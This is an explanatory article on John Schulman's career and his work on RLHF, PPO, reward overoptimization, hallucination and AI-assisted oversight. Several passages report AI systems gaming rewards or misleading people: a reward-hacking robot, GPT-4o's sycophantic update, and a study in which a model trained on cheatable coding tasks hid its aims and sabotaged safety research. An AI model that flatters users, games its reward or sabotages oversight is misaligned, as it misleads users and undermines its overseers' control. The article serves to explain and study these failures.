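# John Schulman on RLHF, post-training and using AI to align AI

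## Schulman's career and how RLHF works

John Schulman is an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, devised one of the most widely used algorithms in reinforcement learning and led the creation of ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error, making behaviour that earns a reward more likely. Schulman is best known for applying it to language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and their judgments supply the reward. RLHF is a central technique of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what the people responsible for them intend. Schulman later worked on alignment full time, first at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic. He is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, which was founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief.

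### Career

Schulman studied physics at Caltech and went to UC Berkeley for a PhD in neuroscience. His last laboratory rotation was with the roboticist Pieter Abbeel, and he enjoyed it enough to switch departments. He worked on making a two-armed robot tie knots, with surgical stitching in mind. Each demonstration took so much special engineering, he told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley, that he doubted such methods would work for anything sophisticated. Deep learning had just produced good results in computer vision, and he concluded that reinforcement learning (RL) was the way to apply deep learning to robots.

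He co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, shortly before finishing his doctorate. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text generator, left him unsure about language models, and that he moved his team to work on them only after GPT-3, in 2020. From 2022 to 2024, he co-led the team that trained the models behind ChatGPT, according to his biography at Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

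Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had run OpenAI's Superalignment team, left the company in May 2024. The team worked on the long-term threat from AI smarter than people, and Leike complained that it had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and said that Schulman would take over its work, according to Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards*. On 28 May OpenAI (2024) listed him as Head of Alignment Science and a member of its new safety committee.

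He stayed less than three months. In August he announced a move to Anthropic, citing a wish to "deepen my focus on AI alignment" and to return to hands-on technical work. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival Anthropic* (2024) reported that he said he was not leaving because of a lack of support. He left Anthropic after about five months. His February 2025 post, in Neowin's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman leaves Anthropic*, praised his colleagues there and mentioned only another opportunity he found "extremely compelling". Fortune (2025) reported that this was Murati's start-up. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) introduced him as its chief scientist.

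### The three stages of RLHF

A language model starts with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. Schulman told Patel that the model's probabilities end up well calibrated because it has to put a probability on every possible continuation. It can also imitate almost any kind of web page or persona. Post-training is everything that comes afterwards. It narrows the model to one persona, a helpful assistant, and changes the goal from imitating text to producing text that people like and find useful.

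Some of this takes very little data. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber. Schulman recalled that his team wrote something like 30 examples in which the model explained that it could not do such things. The correction also applied to abilities the examples didn't cover.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the RLHF recipe that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models. Schulman was one of twenty authors, and Leike and Ryan Lowe led the project.

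First came demonstrations. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts in all. This gave the starting policy. (In RL, the policy is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. For a language model, an action is a token.)

The next step was to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Every pair in a ranking counts as a comparison, so nine answers yield 36. In training, the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means about a 73% chance. The reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose rankings they were trained on about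 72% of the time, close to the rate of about 73% at which the contractors agreed with one another.

In the last stage, the RL stage, the policy answered about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the policy to score higher. OpenAI could then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and repeat the process.

### From TRPO to PPO

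That last stage used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed this algorithm for simulated robots and video games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), building on two methods that Schulman and others published in 2015.

Both improve on the plain policy gradient, which makes each action more or less likely in proportion to its advantage: how much better things went than one would have expected from that situation. Estimating the advantage is hard, because a good result at the end may owe little to any one step. Generalized advantage estimation uses a second network, the value function V, to forecast the reward still to come. After each step one can compute a surprise:

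δ = reward + γ·V(next situation) − V(current situation)

Here γ, usually just below 1, discounts later rewards. The advantage of an action is its own surprise plus all the later ones, each multiplied by a further factor of γλ. With λ at 0, only the immediate surprise counts, which keeps the estimate steady but makes it vulnerable to errors in V. With λ at 1, the estimate is based on the rewards that actually followed and is much noisier. Practitioners choose a value in between.

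The other difficulty is step size. Researchers want to take several training steps on each batch of data, but with the plain policy gradient this often ruins the policy. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) therefore sets a hard limit on how much the policy can change in one update. It quantifies the change using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. TRPO was reliable but complicated, and it did not work with some common network designs, such as those in which the policy and value function share parameters.

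PPO keeps the idea of a limited step and drops most of the machinery. It maximises

the mean of min( r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

The mean runs over all the actions in a batch. A is the estimated advantage of an action. The ratio r is the probability that the current policy gives the action, divided by the probability under the older policy that produced the batch, so r starts at 1. The clip function leaves r unchanged between 1−ε and 1+ε, where ε is typically 0.2, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. The min function takes the smaller of the two products.

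Suppose a word's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.15, so r = 1.5. If the word was a good choice, with A = +2, the unclipped product is 3.0 and the clipped one is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The minimum is 2.4 and stays there if the probability rises further, so training stops pushing it up. If the word was a bad choice, with A = −2, and its probability rose as a side effect of other changes, the products are −3.0 and −2.4. The minimum is −3.0, which still varies with r, so training keeps pushing the probability down. PPO therefore ignores a change beyond the clipping limit only when counting it would increase the objective.

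The clip is softer than TRPO's limit. It removes the incentive to change a given word's probability further, but updates for other words can still change it.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With ε at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. The best variant with a KL penalty instead of the clip averaged 0.74, and the version with neither averaged −0.39, worse than the random policy. On 49 Atari games, PPO beat two rival algorithms in 30 games when they were compared by average reward over all of training. When they were compared by the last 100 episodes, ACER, a more complicated rival, won 28 games and PPO won 19. PPO was appealing because it learned fast and could be implemented by changing a few lines of plain policy gradient code.

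### The KL penalty

RLHF adds a restraint of its own. The reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

reward-model score − β·log( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives the answer, π_start(y|x) is its probability under the model from which RL began, and β sets the price of moving away. If the policy now gives a word a probability of 0.15 where the starting model gave 0.10, the logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.41, and with β at 0.1 that word costs about 0.04 points. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence from the starting model.

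The KL penalty, which is easily confused with PPO's clip, grows with the policy's total distance from where it started. The clip only compares the policy with a recent version of itself and resets with every batch, so many small updates could still add up to a large change. The total distance matters because the reward model learned mostly from answers that the imitation-trained models wrote. Its scores are little better than guesses on text unlike those answers, and an unconstrained policy will find text that scores well but reads badly, a failure that researchers call overoptimization.

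Researchers choose β partly by trial and error. In the first RLHF work on language models, they set a target KL, and a controller adjusted β by at most 2% at each step to stay near it, according to the RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*. The penalty does not cure every side effect of RL. RL made InstructGPT worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, and raising β lowered the reward considerably without ever fully restoring the reading scores. Ouyang and colleagues had more success when they mixed some ordinary pre-training into the RL stage, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on a few tests.

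Computing the KL exactly would mean summing over every possible answer. Schulman's short blog note *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020) compares ways to estimate it from samples. The note defines r as p(x)/q(x), where q is the distribution that produced the samples and p is the one being compared with it. This differs from the r in PPO. In RLHF, the note's r is the starting model's probability divided by the current policy's.

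The obvious estimator is −log r. It is right on average but very noisy, and it comes out negative for about half the samples even though a KL divergence never can. Schulman's remedy was to use

(r − 1) − log r

The average of r over samples from q is exactly 1, so the added term, r − 1, averages zero and leaves the estimate unbiased. Because log r never exceeds r − 1, the result is never negative. For the word that went from 0.10 to 0.15, r is 0.67, and the plain estimator gives 0.41 while Schulman's gives 0.07. For a word that went from 0.15 to 0.10, the plain estimator gives −0.41 and Schulman's gives 0.09. When Schulman tested the estimators on two bell curves lying close together, the standard deviation of the plain one was 20 times the true KL, compared with 1.42 times for the new one. When he moved the curves well apart, the difference was much smaller, at 2 times compared with 1.7.

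PyTorch, the machine-learning toolkit, still includes the estimator from this short note in its RL library and cites Schulman for it. According to its documentation, the estimate is unbiased only if the tokens came from the distribution in question. Schulman designed the formula to measure a distance, but some programs differentiate it to train a model. With the samples held fixed, its average gradient is that of the KL with p and q exchanged, which is a different penalty.

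### What InstructGPT showed

Ouyang and colleagues evaluated the models mainly by asking contractors which answers they preferred, using prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, but no less when it didn't, and it was no less biased.

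All this took far less computing than pre-training GPT-3. Training the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day) and the RL stage took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pre-training. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), a plan that Schulman wrote with Leike and Jeffrey Wu, put the total at under 2% of GPT-3's pre-training compute plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback.

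To check whether the models had merely learned the tastes of the people grading them, Ouyang and colleagues hired separate contractors who had produced no training data. These contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the models had not just learned to please those particular graders. But the new graders came from the same agencies, and neither group had written the customers' prompts, so both were guessing at what the customers wanted. The comparison of sizes also doesn't show that the small model knew more than the large one. GPT-3 could already do much of what people asked if given a careful enough prompt, and RLHF made it do so in response to a plain request.

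### Why chat worked better

A pre-trained model continues text, and instruction-following models such as InstructGPT were meant to continue it helpfully. Schulman told Patel that "complete this text, but in a nice or helpful way" is a poorly defined task, confusing for both the model and the person labelling the data. If someone types half a paragraph, a good answer might finish it, improve it or comment on it. Chat mostly removes this difficulty, because people already have an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave. Schulman found that the chat models had a more coherent personality as a result, and a better sense of their own limits. This fits the way a reward model learns, since it can be no more consistent than the comparisons it is trained on, and labellers who picture the same assistant will disagree less.

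Schulman's work on chat grew out of WebGPT, an earlier project on answering questions with a web browser, where users naturally wanted to ask follow-up questions. His team built the new assistant on GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022, and worked on it for most of that year. Browsing was a feature at first, but the team played it down because the model already knew so much. They later merged the chat data with the instruction-following data.

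Few people at OpenAI expected much from the chat model. Schulman told Manke that GPT-4, which was far stronger, had finished training in August, and that the 30 or 40 friends and relatives who tried the chat model liked it but didn't rave about it. The public response to ChatGPT surprised him. He attributed it to the model being easy to use and to invented facts having perhaps become just rare enough.

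Schulman told Patel that an outsider could have built something close to it with OpenAI's public tools, but only by using RL or several rounds of training in which people corrected the model's own output. A single round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, because a model has trouble fitting text that it would not have produced itself. He also credited post-training with most of GPT-4's improvement since its release, which by then was about 100 points on the Elo scale that ranks chatbots by users' votes.

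### What came after PPO

PPO is no longer the default for language models, but the methods that replaced it still use its main idea. The first part developers dropped was the value function. It is a second large network to store and train, and its forecasts are poor when the only reward arrives at the end of a long answer. Schulman has discussed why value functions are out of favour in an interview that daily.dev summarises.

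The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the best-known replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in its 2024 DeepSeekMath paper and used it the next year for its reasoning model R1. GRPO has the policy answer the same prompt several times and uses the group's average score as the forecast. An answer's advantage is its score minus that average, divided by the spread of the scores. If one of four attempts at a maths problem is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an answer shares the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio, and its original version had a KL penalty that used Schulman's estimator. *Three ways to estimate the KL penalty* (2026) discusses the penalty for PPO and GRPO together because both compare the policy with a reference model at every step.

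Later variants changed the parts that remained. DAPO, which researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, has no KL penalty, as *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods* notes. The penalty served mainly to protect a learned reward model, so it is less necessary when a program checks whether a maths answer is correct. DAPO also raises the upper limit of the clip from 1.2 to 1.28. A word with a probability of 0.01 reaches PPO's usual limit at 0.012, so a rare but good idea is slow to become common. In the same year, Alibaba's Qwen team published GSPO, which computes one ratio for a whole answer instead of one for each token, on the grounds that the reward is also given for the whole answer.

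These methods are used by companies that release their models' weights and describe their training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about their algorithms, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of PPO remains in their systems.

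## Where training on human approval goes wrong

RLHF rewards a model for predicted approval, which is only a stand-in for what people want. Schulman wrote about this kind of gap before anyone used RLHF on a language model. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which he wrote with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and two others, lists research problems related to accidents in machine learning. One is reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward in a way its designers did not intend.

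The running example is a cleaning robot. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one that earns reward for each mess it cleans up can make more messes to clean up. A designer might notice that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more and reward it for using bleach, but the robot can then pour the bleach down the drain. The bleach example illustrates Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

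The paper warned that a neural network used as a reward function may give absurdly high scores to some unusual inputs, and that a system in training will tend to find them. It also predicted that the problem would get worse with agents that act over longer periods, partly because an agent that has found an easy source of reward has no reason to stop using it.

### Measuring overoptimization

Six years later Schulman helped to measure the effect in language models. Repeatedly asking people whether a policy's answers are really improving as it trains against a reward model takes a great many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead of people in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT work and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of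 answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they optimised against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, with no further training. The alternative was RL with PPO. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the gold score starts at zero, the curves that fitted best were

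best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α is the rate at which optimisation improves the answers, and β is the strength of the effect that eventually reverses the improvement. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score under best-of-n is 0.75 at d = 1, peaks at 1.0 at d = 2, then falls to 0.75 at d = 3 and zero at d = 4. At d = 4 the answers are no better than the original policy's, even though the proxy's scores have kept rising. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d = 2 corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers and d = 4 to choosing among about 24 million.

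The RL curve bends more gently than the best-of-n curve. It falls back to zero at about 2.7 times the value of d at its peak, compared with exactly twice for best-of-n. RL also uses much more KL for the same gain, so the same d does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The RL formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

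Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference, but training on the same comparisons four times made none. A larger policy gained less from optimization against the reward model, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller policy's.

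The KL penalty only worked like stopping the training early. The policy halted sooner on the same curve and never reached a better one. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the score mainly to the policy producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Noise in the reward model also means that picking high-scoring answers partly means picking lucky errors, but under simple assumptions this wastes effort without making the answers worse, so the score would level off rather than fall. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after extra length has stopped helping. This suggests collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. By their formula, covering the distance d in k rounds, with a new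 reward model each time, adds β·d·log k to the final score if the coefficients stay the same from round to round.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, so removing the reward model does not remove the problem. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 41%. Their data barely distinguish this rule from growth proportional to the logarithm itself, but they clearly rule out anything close to growth proportional to the number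 of comparisons. Their experiment used neither human judges nor an RL run.

All these studies cover only the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from. Schulman (2023) described RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what people wanted and what they get, in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICML. In InstructGPT, for example, contractors stood in for customers, quick rankings for the contractors' considered views, and a network for the rankings. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that using a gold model leaves out the earlier approximations. They mentioned a simulated robot hand that human raters had rewarded for grasping a ball when it only appeared to do so from the camera's position.

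OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), which Schulman co-wrote, tries to make training more direct for one kind of behaviour, refusing requests. Contractors had to interpret long guidelines about when a model should refuse and in what tone. Tong Mu and colleagues broke the guidelines into small statements that are true or false of an answer, such as whether it contains an apology or lectures the user. A language model judges each statement, and a weighted sum of the results is added to the usual reward. On a combined measure of avoiding unsafe answers and avoiding needless refusals, the method scored 97.1, against 91.7 for a model trained on human safety feedback, which refused too many harmless requests. The method works where designers can write down what they want, but it is harder to write a rule for whether an answer is true.

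### Teaching a model to admit ignorance

In a talk at UC Berkeley in April 2023, Schulman argued that correct demonstrations can teach a model to make things up, The Decoder reported. A pre-trained model already stores many facts, he said, and training on demonstrations mostly teaches it how to use them. Suppose a contractor correctly answers a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the model has that fact, it learns to answer from what it has stored. If it doesn't, it learns to produce a confident title anyway. The contractor can't tell which will happen. If the contractor instead writes "I don't know", a model that has the fact learns to withhold it. Schulman predicted that small models trained to copy ChatGPT's answers would make up more, because they store fewer facts than ChatGPT.

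Demonstrations can show a model how to express doubt, but the right moment to do so depends on what this particular model knows. RL can teach that, because it rewards the model's own attempts. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs 3. A model that is right with probability p can expect

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering. That is positive only when p is above 0.75. At 60% confidence an answer loses 0.6 points on average, and at 90% it gains 0.6. The scheme requires the model to have some sense of its own confidence, and Schulman thought that models did, at least on simple questions.

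He acknowledged that RLHF as OpenAI practised it differed from this scheme. Its reward model, trained on comparisons, gave no useful measure of how much better or more correct one answer was than another. Labellers often lacked the information to check a claim, so they rewarded "what's convincing, what sounds right". Long answers are also harder to judge, since a hundred lines of code may contain a single mistake.

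About 30 examples taught early versions of ChatGPT not to claim it had sent emails. That result is encouraging, but the problem was easier than stopping a model from inventing facts. A model's ability to send email is the same in every conversation, whereas to know whether it remembers a particular person's birthday, it has to consult its own memory each time. Schulman told Patel in 2024 that models were partly calibrated about their knowledge, which was why they didn't "hallucinate that badly", and that fairly simple methods could greatly reduce invented facts but not eliminate them.

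SimpleQA, a test that Schulman helped build, soon gave worse results. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test, which has 4,326 short factual questions with a single answer each. Graders mark every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The last column below applies the +1, 0 and −3 scheme to the published percentages.

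| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | −144 |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | −102 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | −79 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | −54 |

A program that always replied "I don't know" would beat all four. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained with methods refined over several years, declined one question in a hundred. The questions were meant to be hard, and contractors kept only those that at least one of four OpenAI responses got wrong, so the figures are a poor guide to everyday use. They do show how rarely GPT-4o declined to answer when it should have. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, the more confident answers were more often right, but the models were consistently overconfident. The models therefore had the signal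 that Schulman's method needs, though it was distorted. Google researchers later found enough wrong labels and repeated questions in SimpleQA to justify releasing a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025).

In OpenAI's next major account of the problem, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucination begins in pre-training, before any contractor writes an answer. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a well-calibrated pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Schulman's argument about demonstrations may still be right, but on this account perfect demonstrations would not be enough to prevent hallucination.

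Kalai and colleagues come close to Schulman's view of why the problem survives post-training. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, so a guess can only help. Developers who compete on those scores will build models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose the same penalty as the Berkeley argument, but with an explicit threshold. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, and it loses t/(1 − t) points for an error. For a threshold of 75% that gives 3 points, although the paper prints 2. They support the proposal with proofs about incentives and did not train a model on the new scoring.

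Models have since improved a great deal. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a factual benchmark that adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores refusals. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reported a top score of 54, after the company had removed questions that had become too easy. The benchmark also measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't have the right answer, which was 4% of the time for Gemini 4 Argon. The same calculation for GPT-4o on SimpleQA, which has different questions, gives 98%.

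So developers can train a model to hold back, as Schulman said, though they don't publish enough to show whether they used RL with penalties to do it. Knowing more doesn't make a model hold back. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or about two-thirds of those it didn't get right.

### The "very safe" remark

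In the 2024 interview, Patel also asked about a problem worse than invented facts, that training might produce a model that works against people. Schulman replied that RLHF "does feel very safe" because a chat model is only trying to produce a message that a person will like and isn't concerned with anything else in the world. He said that a model using tools over a long series of actions might have an incentive to do "a lot of wacky things" on the way to its result. He still doubted that a well-specified task such as coding an app would lead a model to seek power, but was less sure about an open-ended goal such as making money.

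Within a year, events cast doubt on the first part of the remark. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days because the model had become strikingly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI had released the update after it did well in automated tests and in trials with users, although some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off.

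This is the kind of overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured, with users' ratings as the proxy. It doesn't refute what Schulman meant, since the model was pursuing nothing beyond a pleasing message. But he had treated that narrow goal as what made the model safe, and a pleasing message can harm the person who reads it.

His caveat about tools has held up better than the reassurance. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL on real Anthropic coding environments that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It reasoned about hiding its aims, and it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time in a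 test that asked it to help with safety research.

The researchers then applied ordinary RLHF with chat-style prompts. The model behaved well in conversation, the setting Schulman had in mind, but continued to misbehave in many tasks where it acted as an agent. The set-up made cheating more likely than usual, because the researchers supplied knowledge of how to cheat and chose environments they knew to be vulnerable. They also found a simple remedy for the wider misbehaviour. It mostly disappeared when the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this case, although the model still cheated.

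A theoretical result from 2026 gives a reason to expect more trouble as agents take on longer work. Aouad and colleagues describe a model by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy in which an agent pursues a goal defined by outcomes and can choose among a very large number of outcomes. The result is catastrophic with high probability. The theorem concerns an idealised agent, and it is unclear how closely any real system resembles it. Researchers can now measure cheating in real agents by giving them programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. But according to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), researchers still lack a theory of when and why agents cheat.

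### Did RLHF speed up a race?

Some people who worry about AI complain instead that RLHF worked too well commercially. In the comments on Paul Christiano's 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that the effect was equivalent to $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

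Christiano, who had led much of the early RLHF research at OpenAI, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers cannot make much progress on harder alignment problems until someone has put the basic solution into practice and seen how it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also rely on learning from costly human judgments. He thought RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at that point because imitation learning worked nearly as well, and that others would have adopted RLHF anyway. He also thought that holding it back would have hidden what the models could do and made later progress more abrupt. He guessed that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. But he did not think that progress on RLHF was automatically progress on alignment, and he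 wanted researchers to show that each project addressed an important failure.

The two disagreed less about the numbers than it first seemed. Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano was happy to accept that ChatGPT had added 2% to 5% to it. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the extra money did several times more harm than average, because more of it went directly to AGI.

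Christiano and Habryka disagreed more sharply about whether ChatGPT needed RLHF. Christiano thought that training on good sample dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that the chat format and easy access explained most of the excitement. Schulman thought that repeated human correction could have come close without RL but a single round of demonstrations could not, which partly supports each of them. The InstructGPT results support Habryka's view on usefulness, though demonstrations produced some of the gain.

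Christiano wrote in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. He added that Schulman, who had a background in RL and had moved to language models after GPT-3, would have done "this or something else equally good" without the earlier RLHF work. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety and would probably not have pursued RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to commercial AI.

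## Using AI systems to supervise and align other AI systems

RLHF works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. In OpenAI's August 2022 alignment plan, Jan Leike, Schulman and Jeffrey Wu did not expect people to always be able to do this. People would struggle to find every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper, and a model trained on their approval might learn to tell them what they wanted to hear. The three proposed using AI to supervise AI, and eventually having it do almost all the intellectual work of alignment research.

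### The 2022 plan

OpenAI would start with RLHF, which it already used on its products. It would then train models to help people evaluate other models' work, an approach called scalable oversight. Finally, it would train models to do alignment research, with people mostly reviewing the results.

The evaluation stage relied on recursive reward modelling, in which researchers train an assistant on a task people can judge, then use it to help people judge a harder one. OpenAI had tried this with book summaries. Someone who hasn't read a book can't easily judge a summary of it, but can compare the summary with a model's summaries of the chapters.

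Leike, Schulman and Wu knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and they thought one would be very hard to find. They therefore aimed for a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. People would still have to check its output, but they assumed that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, especially with AI help. They also assumed that the system needs human-level ability only in the relevant fields, and that such a narrow system is easier to align than a general-purpose one. Language models looked suitable because they had already absorbed a lot about human values from text and did not pursue goals of their own by default.

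The three acknowledged several weaknesses in their approach. The most serious is that the least capable model that could help with alignment research might be too dangerous if it was not properly aligned. Researchers would then have to solve alignment before a model could help them with it. An assistant's subtle biases might also grow as it helped to judge other models. Finally, the hardest part of alignment might have little to do with the training signal.

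Schulman discussed the plan on the podcast TalkRL in 2022. He said he was working on AI help for human judges. Others at OpenAI were starting to explore automated alignment research, which he called "the furthest down the road". In July 2023 OpenAI made automated alignment research the official goal of its new Superalignment team, which lasted ten months. The team was supposed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and solve the core technical problems within four years.

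### Helping people to judge

Schulman had already worked on one way to make answers easier to check. WebGPT, which he and 17 colleagues published in 2021, was a version of GPT-3 with a text-only web browser. It could search, follow links and save quotations from the pages it found. Once it had enough quotations, it stopped browsing and wrote an answer that cited them.

Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of anything from science to current events. The raters often knew nothing about the topic. Schulman told TalkRL that judging detailed answers would have been really hard for them without citations, which let them check whether a source supported a claim.

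OpenAI trained WebGPT on about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model chose one. Raters preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. But a citation only shows that some source agrees with a claim. The WebGPT paper warned that a sufficiently capable model would pick sources that people find convincing, whether or not they fairly represented the evidence, and reported early signs of this.

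The checking was also slow. A rater might spend half an hour comparing two answers, and training used only the final verdict. OpenAI had collected separate ratings for qualities such as coherence and factual accuracy, but Schulman said they added little, which he found frustrating.

A model can also help a person judge another model's answer by writing a critique that points out its flaws. The 2022 plan reported that model-written critiques increased the number of flaws people found in summaries by 50% on average. The gain held up even when people had written the summaries to be plausible but wrong, which makes the result more relevant to deception. Leike and Wu helped run the experiment, but Schulman did not. Their paper, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), also found that models could often recognise a poor answer when they could not, or did not, explain what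 was wrong with it. That is a problem because the method relies on critiques to tell people about the flaws a model detects.

OpenAI later applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), reviewers preferred a model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring bugs. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone.

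### Training models to check answers

A model can check another model's solutions to math problems. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Karl Cobbe, Schulman and colleagues collected 8,500 school-level problems. They trained one model, the generator, to solve them, and had it write 100 solutions to each training problem. They marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict which solutions were right. For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the verifier chose the one it rated most likely to be right.

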